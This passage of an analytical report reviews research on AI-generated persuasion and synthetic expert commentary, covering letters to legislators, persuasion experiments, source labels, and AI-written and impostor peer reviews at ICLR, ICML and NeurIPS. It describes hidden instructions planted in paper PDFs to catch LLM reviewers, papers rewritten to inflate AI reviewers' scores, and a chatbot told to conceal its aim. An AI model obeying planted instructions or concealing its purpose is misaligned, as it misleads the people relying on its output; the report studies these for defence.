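In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran the best-known experiment on officials, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and OpenAI's GPT-3 produced new letters from these examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators across the United States, choosing at random between human and AI letters, and counted the replies. They reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was obviously robotic or made no sense.

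Overall reply rates differed by only about two percentage points. They were nearly identical on gun control and health. On education, the AI letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could easily have been chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for the AI letters was about four points lower.

One GPT-3 letter introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", which at least one legislator noticed. Another began as a rifle owner's complaint and ended by arguing for the other side. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to watch for such mistakes and for a lack of local detail. Current models seldom make them, and anyone can tell a model to mention a local school or road. The two-point gap is therefore best read as a historical upper limit on how much a letter's AI origin might put legislators off.

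A reply is also a weak measure of influence, because an office can answer a letter out of courtesy. The experiment did not track what legislators later said or how they voted. Students wrote the human letters for the experiment, so it could not show whether legislators would have favoured a letter from a real constituent with a real grievance.

The result applies only partly to expert commentary. A constituent needs no qualification beyond living in the district, so the letters did not have to imitate expertise. An official who receives a comment from a supposed specialist in AI evaluation has more to check, such as an employer and past publications, and more reason to check it. Kreps and Kriner's broader point still applies. Legislators used to take the effort of writing as a sign that a constituent cared about an issue, and LLMs weaken that signal, as they did with tailored cover letters.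 Kreps and Kriner expected legislators to respond by relying more on polls and public meetings and less on the volume of mail.

### How far the argument alone persuades

Synthetic expert commentary could persuade people because of what it argues or because of who seems to be arguing. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure the effect of the arguments. The largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included four experiments with 6,923 people. Its human experts were experts in persuasion, such as champion debaters, not in the subjects they argued about. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI, and nobody claimed a credential.

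In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Relative to a chat about something unrelated, AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had less effect than the AI systems even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

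The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

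Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly participants felt that the partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05). If a comment on an AI rule contains 37 technical claims, each one could therefore make it more persuasive, even the false ones, unless the official who reads it checks them. Specialists would probably catch more errors, but checking 37 claims takes far longer than generating them.

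When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This is reassuring for elections a year away, but less so for decisions made soon after exposure, such as a committee vote the following week.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by an overlapping team, reports two experiments with 14,779 people that found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. Supplying information changed attitudes, but there was no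 evidence that it led people to sign petitions or donate. Therefore, even if an experiment found that officials were more favourable to a safety claim after reading a comment, it would not show that they regulate differently.

These participants had also agreed to a paid conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, they randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these finished with one openly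 persuasive conversation.

The stealthy version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. One reason for the stealthy version's smaller effect is that after five weeks, only a third of the people using it had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings, but 40% still never encountered the argument.

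Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. The implication is different for expert commentary, because some recipients have asked for it. Officials running a consultation request comments, and conference organizers request reviewers' reports that they intend to use. Someone who sends either group a synthetic comment doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, so this case is closer to the open conversation than to the stealthy assistant. But it lacks the back-and-forth, and an overworked official may only skim the comment. An operator who posts synthetic commentary on social media, hoping a policymaker will see it, faces much the same problem as the stealthy chatbot.

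### What a claimed identity adds

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a credential by keeping the text the same and changing only its supposed source. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as research on geoengineering or payment for college athletes. The researchers randomly told participants that a human policy expert had written the message, that an expert AI model had written it, or nothing about its source.

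The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages labeled as written by a human expert raised it about one point more than those labeled as written by AI or left unlabeled, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the human-expert label's advantage over the AI label ran from −0.8 to 2.9 points, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The label also did not affect how accurate people thought the message was. Most participants believed what they had been told about the author, including 89% of those in the human-expert group.

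This is fairly good evidence that a vague claim to expertise adds little to a persuasive argument, but weaker evidence about the effect of a detailed false identity. The label "policy expert" came without a name, a university or any publications. Because the researchers had asked GPT-4o to use expert endorsement as a persuasive technique in every message, even readers who saw no label read appeals to authority in the text. The messages also gave reasons that readers could weigh for themselves. A credential could matter much more for a report of tests on an unreleased model, which most readers could not check.

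Whether people think a source is human seems to matter in some circumstances. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debate it with a chatbot. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Relative to a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among participants who knew their partner was an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought it was human. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

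The three human identities worked equally well, though none was a medical authority, so being thought human helped even without relevant expertise. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human. Doubters may be harder to persuade, and excluding them only from the human-label groups could exaggerate the advantage. The researchers found that the excluded participants differed from the others in gender but not in age, education or initial belief, and that the result held after adjusting for gender.

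Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found that labeling the source as human or AI made no meaningful difference in a very similar experiment on conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, or that public opinion of chatbots had worsened between the two experiments. Legislators may likewise ignore the source of commentary on AI safety if they think the risk is remote, but look at it closely if they expect to be blamed for a disaster.

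Information about motive has a clearer effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three versions of a conversation with the same persuasive chatbot, which a campaign had supposedly sent. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without any notice, and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for, how to do so and to conceal its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

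The plain label may have failed because at least 98% of every group already realised that they were talking to an AI. A reader who takes a comment for a professor's own work would learn much more from such a label. The instructions were also a strong treatment, because they revealed an attempt at concealment as well as a purpose, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Even so, the halving is the clearest effect of disclosure in these experiments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that people found an LLM less persuasive when they had heard that it was politically biased. For AI safety, this suggests that requiring commenters to say who paid them and what for could protect readers better than requiring them to disclose their use of AI, provided they answered truthfully.

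Earlier research seemed to show a larger penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI, especially in comparison with a human expert. The results may conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. People can say an AI's argument is weak and still change their minds because of it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading. Officials who are asked whether fake experts would influence them may likewise sincerely say no and be wrong.

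### When an AI system reads first

An agency that receives thousands of comments, or a conference that receives thousands of papers, may have an LLM summarise or rank them before anyone reads them. If the LLM gives more weight to comments that are signed by a professor or have many references, a forger could make a comment more prominent by adding a false signature or invented references. Officials would see only the ranking or summary, and might not know that the signature or references had affected it.

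Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, give some idea of how LLMs judge claims they cannot check. They first used an LLM, under human supervision, to identify the persuasive techniques in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority, which shows how popular the technique is among people who spread misinformation. But true claims cite authorities too, and without knowing how often they do, nobody can tell from this figure whether an appeal to authority makes a claim more likely to be false.

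The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training had ended. It answered as 50 simulated American adults, using a scale from 1 to 7. Without extra guidance, the model rated true claims only 0.77 points higher than false ones, and a reminder to think about accuracy didn't help. A briefing on common persuasive techniques, which warned that these techniques don't by themselves make a claim false, widened the gap to 2.06 points.

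The warning was essential for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims the model had no factual basis to judge, the gap between true and false claims was 0.88 points without a briefing. The briefing without the warning halved the gap to 0.44, because the model rated true claims lower but did not judge false ones any better. With the warning added, the gap rose to 1.96. An agency that only told its software to beware of impressive credentials could therefore penalise real experts.

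Humans gained less from the same briefing. Among 749 American adults, it did not significantly change the average gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. It did widen the gap by 0.42 points on claims that participants found unfamiliar, and it did not reduce their belief in true claims. The briefing might be worth trying with officials, since most AI safety claims would be unfamiliar to most of them.

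Both models are well behind the current leaders. An LLM generated all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so a briefing that helped a model recognise AI rhetoric would have seemed to improve its judgement of truth. The researchers also never changed a title, an institution or a citation while keeping the claim the same, so their results show how much an LLM's judgement depends on its instructions, but not how much a professor's signature would affect it.

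An agency could cheaply test whether signatures and citations affect how its software treats comments. It could run a few hundred genuine comments through the software several times, changing only the signature or adding a reference to a nonexistent paper. Any change in a comment's score or its place in the summary would show how much a forger could gain. The agency could then remove names and affiliations before processing comments, as journals do when they hide authors from reviewers. This would protect unknown commenters, but it would also discard useful information when a comment's value depends on its author's access to a model. Credentials mentioned in the body of a comment would also be hard to remove.

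### Testing a false credential on an AI safety claim

None of these experiments put a false credential on an AI safety claim. Huber and colleagues varied a real name on a finance paper, and Gallegos and colleagues varied a vague label on messages about policies unrelated to AI safety. An experiment on false credentials in AI safety would need to vary the credential and the quality of the claim separately, because a credential does the most damage when it persuades people of something false.

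Participants could read short comments on the results of a safety test. Half the comments would be sound, and the other half would contain a flaw that specialists had agreed on beforehand, such as a conclusion about sabotage drawn from a test that the model could recognise as a test. The experimenters would randomly give each comment no signature, an unfamiliar name, or the name of an invented senior researcher at an invented evaluation organisation. Using invented people would avoid attributing made-up comments to real scientists, but the experimenters would still have to reveal the deception at the end.

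The comments should also vary in whether readers can check them, with some including the data behind the claim and others relying on private access to a model. In theory, a credential should matter more when readers can't check the claim. If it mattered just as much when they could, readers would be using it to avoid checks they could have made. Another group could see ten invented supporters instead of one, to test whether readers treat a longer list as more evidence.

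Suppose, for illustration, that readers accept 60% of sound comments and 30% of flawed ones when the comments are unsigned. They are then twice as likely to accept a sound comment as a flawed one, a likelihood ratio of 2. If adding the invented researcher's name raises these figures to 70% and 45%, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Readers would accept more sound comments, but their acceptance would be weaker evidence that a comment is sound. An experiment that used only sound comments would detect the increase in acceptance but not the fall in the ratio.

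Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% at the usual significance level and statistical power takes about 160 independent judgements in each group. Smaller effects need far more. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 1,500 participants to detect a difference of 3 points out of 100. Few governments have that many staff working on AI policy, so each participant would have to judge several comments, and the analysis would have to account for similarities among each person's judgements. Machine-learning researchers should also take part, since they might recognise that the organisation does not exist.

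Experimenters should record what participants do as well as what they believe. They could note whether participants search for the author, open the data, ask for more evidence or recommend the comment to a superior. A legislative aide who is impressed by a title but always checks it is much less likely to be misled than one who passes the comment on without checking.

The same materials would also work for testing LLMs, which could judge every version thousands of times at little cost. But a thousand answers from one model are not independent, so the experimenters would need to test many models. They would also need to repeat the test whenever an agency changed its software. If many agencies relied on the same model, a false credential that got past the model at one agency would probably get past it at all of them.

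## AI-written reviews and false reviewers at AI conferences

Researchers can study synthetic commentary in peer review without staging an experiment, because the largest AI conferences already receive it and have begun to count it. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and often have as much prestige as journals. Three of the largest in machine learning are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). They review much technical research on AI safety, including work on how to test models and keep them from misbehaving. A company or campaigner can later cite acceptance at one of these conferences as a trust signal.

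### What an acceptance is worth

Hiring committees and funders rely on the same signal. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) use five years of public first-round ratings to estimate how informative it is. Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so they define it as what its reviewers' ratings have in common. They simulate a conference that accepts 32% of the papers it reviews, as ICLR did in 2024 and 2025, and count how many of the accepted papers are in the top 32% by quality.

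| ICLR year | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Papers in the top tenth that reviewers reject | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% | 3.8 |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% | 3.0 |

The simulated shares imply that in 2023 a paper in the top 32% was 4.4 times as likely to be accepted as a paper outside it. By 2027 it was only 3.0 times as likely, so an acceptance should still raise a reader's opinion of a paper, but by less than in 2023.

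AI-written reviews may have had little to do with this decline. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of the drop between 2026 and 2027 to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, and their data don't test whether AI writing tools caused the surge in submissions. However, if several reviewers pasted a paper into the same LLM, their method would count the shared opinion as quality. AI-written reviews could therefore make the process look more reliable without improving it.

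The surge at least explains why reviewers are tempted to hand reviews to an LLM. If each review took three hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, the first round for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years of researchers' time.

### ICLR 2026

In November 2025, authors who had submitted papers to ICLR 2026 began posting odd reviews online. One reviewer had complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures, according to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. Another had pasted in an LLM's answer, including its opening remarks to the user.

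ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could check how common this was. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a new AI-text detector on all 75,800 of them. The detector sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Pangram sells the detector, so it gains from results that suggest the problem is serious and the tool is reliable. Emi's main defence is a control test on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, in which the detector classed none as fully AI-generated. It wrongly reported light AI editing in about 1 in 1,000 reviews and heavy AI editing in about 1 in 10,000.

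Errors of that size cannot explain the result. Even if humans had written all 75,800 reviews, a detector that wrongly classed 1 in 1,000 as fully AI-generated would have flagged only about 76. Flagging 15,899 by mistake would require an error rate of about one in five.

The control is less informative about reviews that a human drafted and an LLM rewrote, because hardly anyone could have produced one in 2022. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors frequently classed human reviews as AI-written after an LLM had polished them. Some of the 15,899 reviews Pangram flagged may therefore contain a reviewer's own judgement in an LLM's words.

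The scan also cannot show whether a reviewer read the paper. One reviewer might study it, write rough notes and have an LLM turn them into paragraphs. Another might upload the file unread and write up the LLM's opinion in their own words. The scan would probably flag the first review and pass the second, although only the second reviewer falsely claims to have judged the paper.

ICLR's 2026 policies allowed reviewers to use LLMs but required them to disclose any use and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. After the complaints, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine more closely. Reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references would face penalties, up to the rejection of their own papers.

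According to ICLR's later retrospective, the organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews and recommend a decision. The email named only reviews that both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated, and area chairs considered this result alongside other signs of poor quality. ICLR said it would remove reviewers whom area chairs had repeatedly flagged for low-quality work. It did not publish how many reviews both detectors had flagged.

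Requiring two detectors to agree helps protect honest reviewers, but detectors respond to similar features of style, so a reviewer whose prose happens to resemble an LLM's could easily trigger both. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 human review in 1,000, both would flag the same human review more often than the one time in a million expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

### ICML's hidden phrases

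ICML could catch AI use without relying on style. For its 2026 conference, it offered two policies. The conservative one banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues report that authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half would accept either. ICML never imposed the ban on a reviewer who had strongly preferred the permissive policy.

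*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers tested for LLM-written reviews. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an LLM to include both in any review. A human reading the paper would not normally see the instruction. If a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and pasted in the answer, the review usually contained both phrases. An honest reviewer would almost never write both by chance, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

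The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers without completing peer review because their designated reviewers had broken the ban. ICML requires many authors to review in exchange for having their own work considered.

Reports of the case disagree about how many of these "reciprocal" reviewers there were. The correct number is 398, which Kim and colleagues confirm, and some of the 398 were responsible for more than one paper. Agarwal and colleagues originally wrote that all 506 reviewers were reciprocal, but corrected the figure on 26 March. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

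The organisers estimate that the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews covered by the ban is about 1 in 10,000. This is much stricter than an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for each review, at which a detector would wrongly flag about five of them.

The trade-off for this accuracy is that the test misses most AI use. A reviewer can delete the phrases, rewrite the answer, or give the LLM only their own notes. The method was also public for almost the whole review period. LLMs sometimes ignored the instruction, but that explains little of the gap, because most models followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' trials. The test flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban. Even if models had followed the instruction only half the time, the corrected figure would be only 3%.

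### Why 1% and 21% are compatible

The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at ICML, but this figure is not directly comparable with ICLR's 21%. Pangram checked every ICLR review for AI style, and ICLR allowed some AI use. ICML's organisers tested for one careless way of breaking a ban on AI use, and acted only against people who had agreed to the ban.

Kim and colleagues, a team that included several ICML organisers, also applied Pangram's detector to a sample of ICML reviews and surveyed the conference's reviewers. Their results allow a comparison within one conference.

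| Method | What it counts | AI use banned | Some AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Pangram's detector | Reviews of papers under each policy that it classes as AI-generated or mixed | 48% | 63% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who say they used an LLM at all | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who report a use their policy forbade | 22.5% | 36.5% |

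Estimates under the ban range from 1.5% to 48%. The true share of reviews with some AI involvement probably lies between these, but the survey is too limited to show where. It drew 1,486 responses from a committee of almost 20,000 and excluded everyone caught by the hidden phrases. People who had broken the rules undetected may also have been reluctant to admit it, even anonymously. The detector, meanwhile, may overcount, because the policy allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, and some of these may leave traces that it flags as AI.

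None of the methods here counts synthetic expert commentary itself, because much of the LLM use left the judgement to reviewers. Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 74% had it polish their own text and 67% used it to understand the paper. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, both of which the policy banned. In the same group, 41% used it to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention but which is close to the core task of reviewing. Reviewers who admitted improper use often blamed their workload or uncertainty about the rules.

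The reviewers' answers about responsibility are more worrying. About 17% of those who had used an LLM would not fully stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. One reviewer admitted that the LLM may sometimes have changed their final judgement.

Area chairs use LLMs too, and ICML gave them no specific rules. Of the 160 who answered, 47% had used one, and nearly half of those who described their use said they had used it to combine different reviewers' views. So for some papers, one LLM may have written a review and another may have summarised the reviews for the area chair making the recommendation.

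### Effects on scores and acceptance

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to AI as well as the writing. Average scores can't establish this, because lenient or hurried reviewers may use AI more, or reviewers who use AI may happen to get better papers. According to the blog post on the ICLR data, earlier analyses had found AI-generated reviews harsher. The post also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

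*The AI review lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2025), as summarised in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same ICLR papers, so differences between papers could not explain differences in scores. At least 15.8% of the reviews studied were AI-assisted. These gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, and receiving one raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%. But different people wrote the two kinds of review, so some of the score gap could still reflect who chooses to use AI.

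Kim and colleagues avoided that problem because ICML let them assign policies at random. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, they switched 1,686 to reviewers who had to follow the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. In a second comparison, they randomly assigned the policy to reviewers who would accept either. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points.

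This is strong evidence that the choice between the two policies hardly affected which papers got in. It is much weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because so many reviewers ignored the ban. In the second comparison, Pangram's detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written among those assigned to the ban and 35% among the others, so the policy changed AI involvement in only about 13 reviews out of 100. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.14 points, the two groups would differ by about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.067 to 0.071, so this comparison would have missed an effect as large as the one that Russo Latona and colleagues found. (The two conferences use different rating scales, so the calculation is only rough.)

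Reviews written under the permissive policy were about 7% longer in the comparison between papers, and area chairs rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that advantage. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. LLMs have probably made length a weaker sign of care, as they did with tailoring in cover letters on Freelancer.com.

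Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared how well human and AI reviews predicted ICLR's decisions. For each of 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, they averaged the human scores and the AI scores separately. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher human average than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher AI average 71% of the time. AI scores therefore predicted the decisions better than chance, which would give 50%, but less well than human scores did.

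This comparison is probably unfair to the AI reviews. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. ICLR had also told area chairs which reviews its detectors had flagged, so the chairs may have given those reviews less weight. An area chair's decision is also an imperfect measure of whether a paper is right.

### What hidden AI reviews do to independence

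A stronger objection to undisclosed AI reviews is that they reduce the number of separate opinions without anyone noticing. ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the 21% of reviews that Pangram flagged were spread at random, 61% of papers with four reviews would have had at least one flagged review, and 20% two or more. An area chair who saw the same chatbot's objection in two reviews could mistake it for two independent findings.

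To test how alike AI opinions are, Baumann and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If the agents had agreed because they all recognised good papers, they should also have agreed more with the humans. Much of their agreement probably comes from tastes and habits that LLMs share, although human scores are also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them.

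The AI agents also asked the same things about very different papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The effect was smaller in reviews actually submitted to ICLR, where pairs of fully AI-generated reviews averaged 0.486 on a measure of similarity in meaning and wording, compared with 0.467 for other pairs. But the effect appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas, so safety research is unlikely to be an exception.

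Shared habits also make AI reviewers easy to exploit. Baumann and colleagues asked an LLM to rewrite a paper, given its source file and an AI review. The rewrite did not improve the science, but AI reviewers scored it 0.45 points higher on average. No current conference rule forbids this, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. An author with a weak safety result could therefore get a higher score from every reviewer who had secretly delegated the review to an AI. Several newer models have since overtaken the ones Baumann and colleagues used, so conferences would need to repeat the test to know whether the weakness remains.

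### The case for permitted AI assistance

Human reviewers are easy to improve on in some respects. Kim and colleagues recall an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. A tired reviewer who uses an LLM to look for errors may check an AI safety paper more thoroughly than they would alone.

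By late 2026 the comparison had moved further in AI's favour. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

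Some conferences have openly used AI to help with peer review. At ICLR 2025, an LLM commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative. In 2026, another large conference, AAAI, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

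Of the ICML reviewers who used an LLM, 76% said it saved time and 76% said it improved their reviews, though people are poor judges of their own work. Allowing LLMs also helps reviewers who think clearly but write awkward English, whom readers may wrongly suspect of using AI. A reviewer who worked under the permissive policy argues in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* that conferences should disqualify people who repeatedly write bad reviews, whatever tools they use.

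*AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more*, a forum post on the ICML case, makes the opposing argument on grounds of accountability, that LLMs let reviewers outsource judgement until nobody can trace who made it. Emi reports a related point by the economist Alex Imas, that checking the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper, so easily produced AI reviews may crowd out human judgement before anyone knows whether they are better.

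These arguments are easier to reconcile if the conference itself provides and labels the AI review. Area chairs then know how many humans read the paper, and the organisers can choose the model, test it for bias and keep a record of its inputs. A reviewer who secretly submits the same text adds only what the conference could have generated for a few cents, and misleads the area chair about how many people agreed. When Kim and colleagues asked about fully automated, labelled reviews, 54% of respondents supported some form of trial and 30% were opposed.

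### The latest rules

For its 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited AI help, but anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. Authors do not see this material, but senior organisers can compare it with the final review. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch, or the use of AI to write the original assessment, as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers.

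This addresses the main weakness of Pangram's scan, which could not tell whether a reviewer had used an LLM to polish their own opinion or to produce the opinion itself. However, a dishonest reviewer can also have an LLM write the rough "original" notes, or not disclose using AI. ICLR would then have to rely on detectors again.

NeurIPS has moved from a ban towards a controlled trial. In 2025, it told reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM. Its 2026 handbook forbids sharing them with "unsanctioned" LLMs, which allows for a tool that the conference provides. In the 2026 experiment, participating reviewers work without AI on some papers and can use an LLM built into the reviewing site on others, either freely or with structured guidance. This design should reveal more about the effects of AI help than ICML's trial could, because the organisers control the tool. The conference's track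 for position papers, which argue for a view, is stricter and requires reviewers to commit to not writing reviews with AI.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the instruction when converting a paper to another format. Auer assumed the authors had planted it to win a good review, and initially rejected the paper. Auer objected that a trap treats all reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who ran ICML's test, replied that researchers had given it "overwhelming support".

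The NeurIPS version may be less reliable than ICML's. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. One of the phrases it requested was "The claims of the paper". An honest reviewer could easily write those words, and a dishonest one who learned the phrases could delete them. The organisers declined to discuss the details, so outsiders cannot tell what other evidence the organisers require before accusing someone.

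### False reviewers with genuine university addresses

All these rules assume that reviewers are who they claim to be. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 cases in which researchers used false profiles to pose as other people so they could review their own papers. Staff at OpenReview, the nonprofit platform that many AI conferences use to manage reviewing, found the profiles in investigations in 2024 and 2025.

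The fraud exploited how conferences recruit reviewers. Large conferences need thousands of reviewers within days, so many of them invite volunteers to sign up online. A dishonest researcher signed up with a real colleague's name, employer and publications, but gave an email address that the researcher controlled. The organisers looked at the publications and saw a qualified reviewer. The impostor then expressed interest in reviewing their own paper, or adjusted the false profile so that the assignment software would rate it a good match for that paper. If assigned the paper, they wrote a favourable review. Some impostors created several false reviewers to improve their chances, and others traded good reviews with an accomplice.

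OpenReview verified all 94 email addresses by sending each one a link, which someone then clicked, but this did not stop the false reviewers. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses (aliases), so someone with a genuine account could create an address resembling a colleague's name. The false reviewers were impersonated experts, in the terms used earlier.

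Shah and colleagues do not report that the impostors used AI, and the fraud did not require it, since a person can write a glowing review of their own paper without help. LLMs could still make the fraud easier to sustain, because a conference usually gives each reviewer several papers, and someone posing as an expert has to write plausible reviews of the other papers too.

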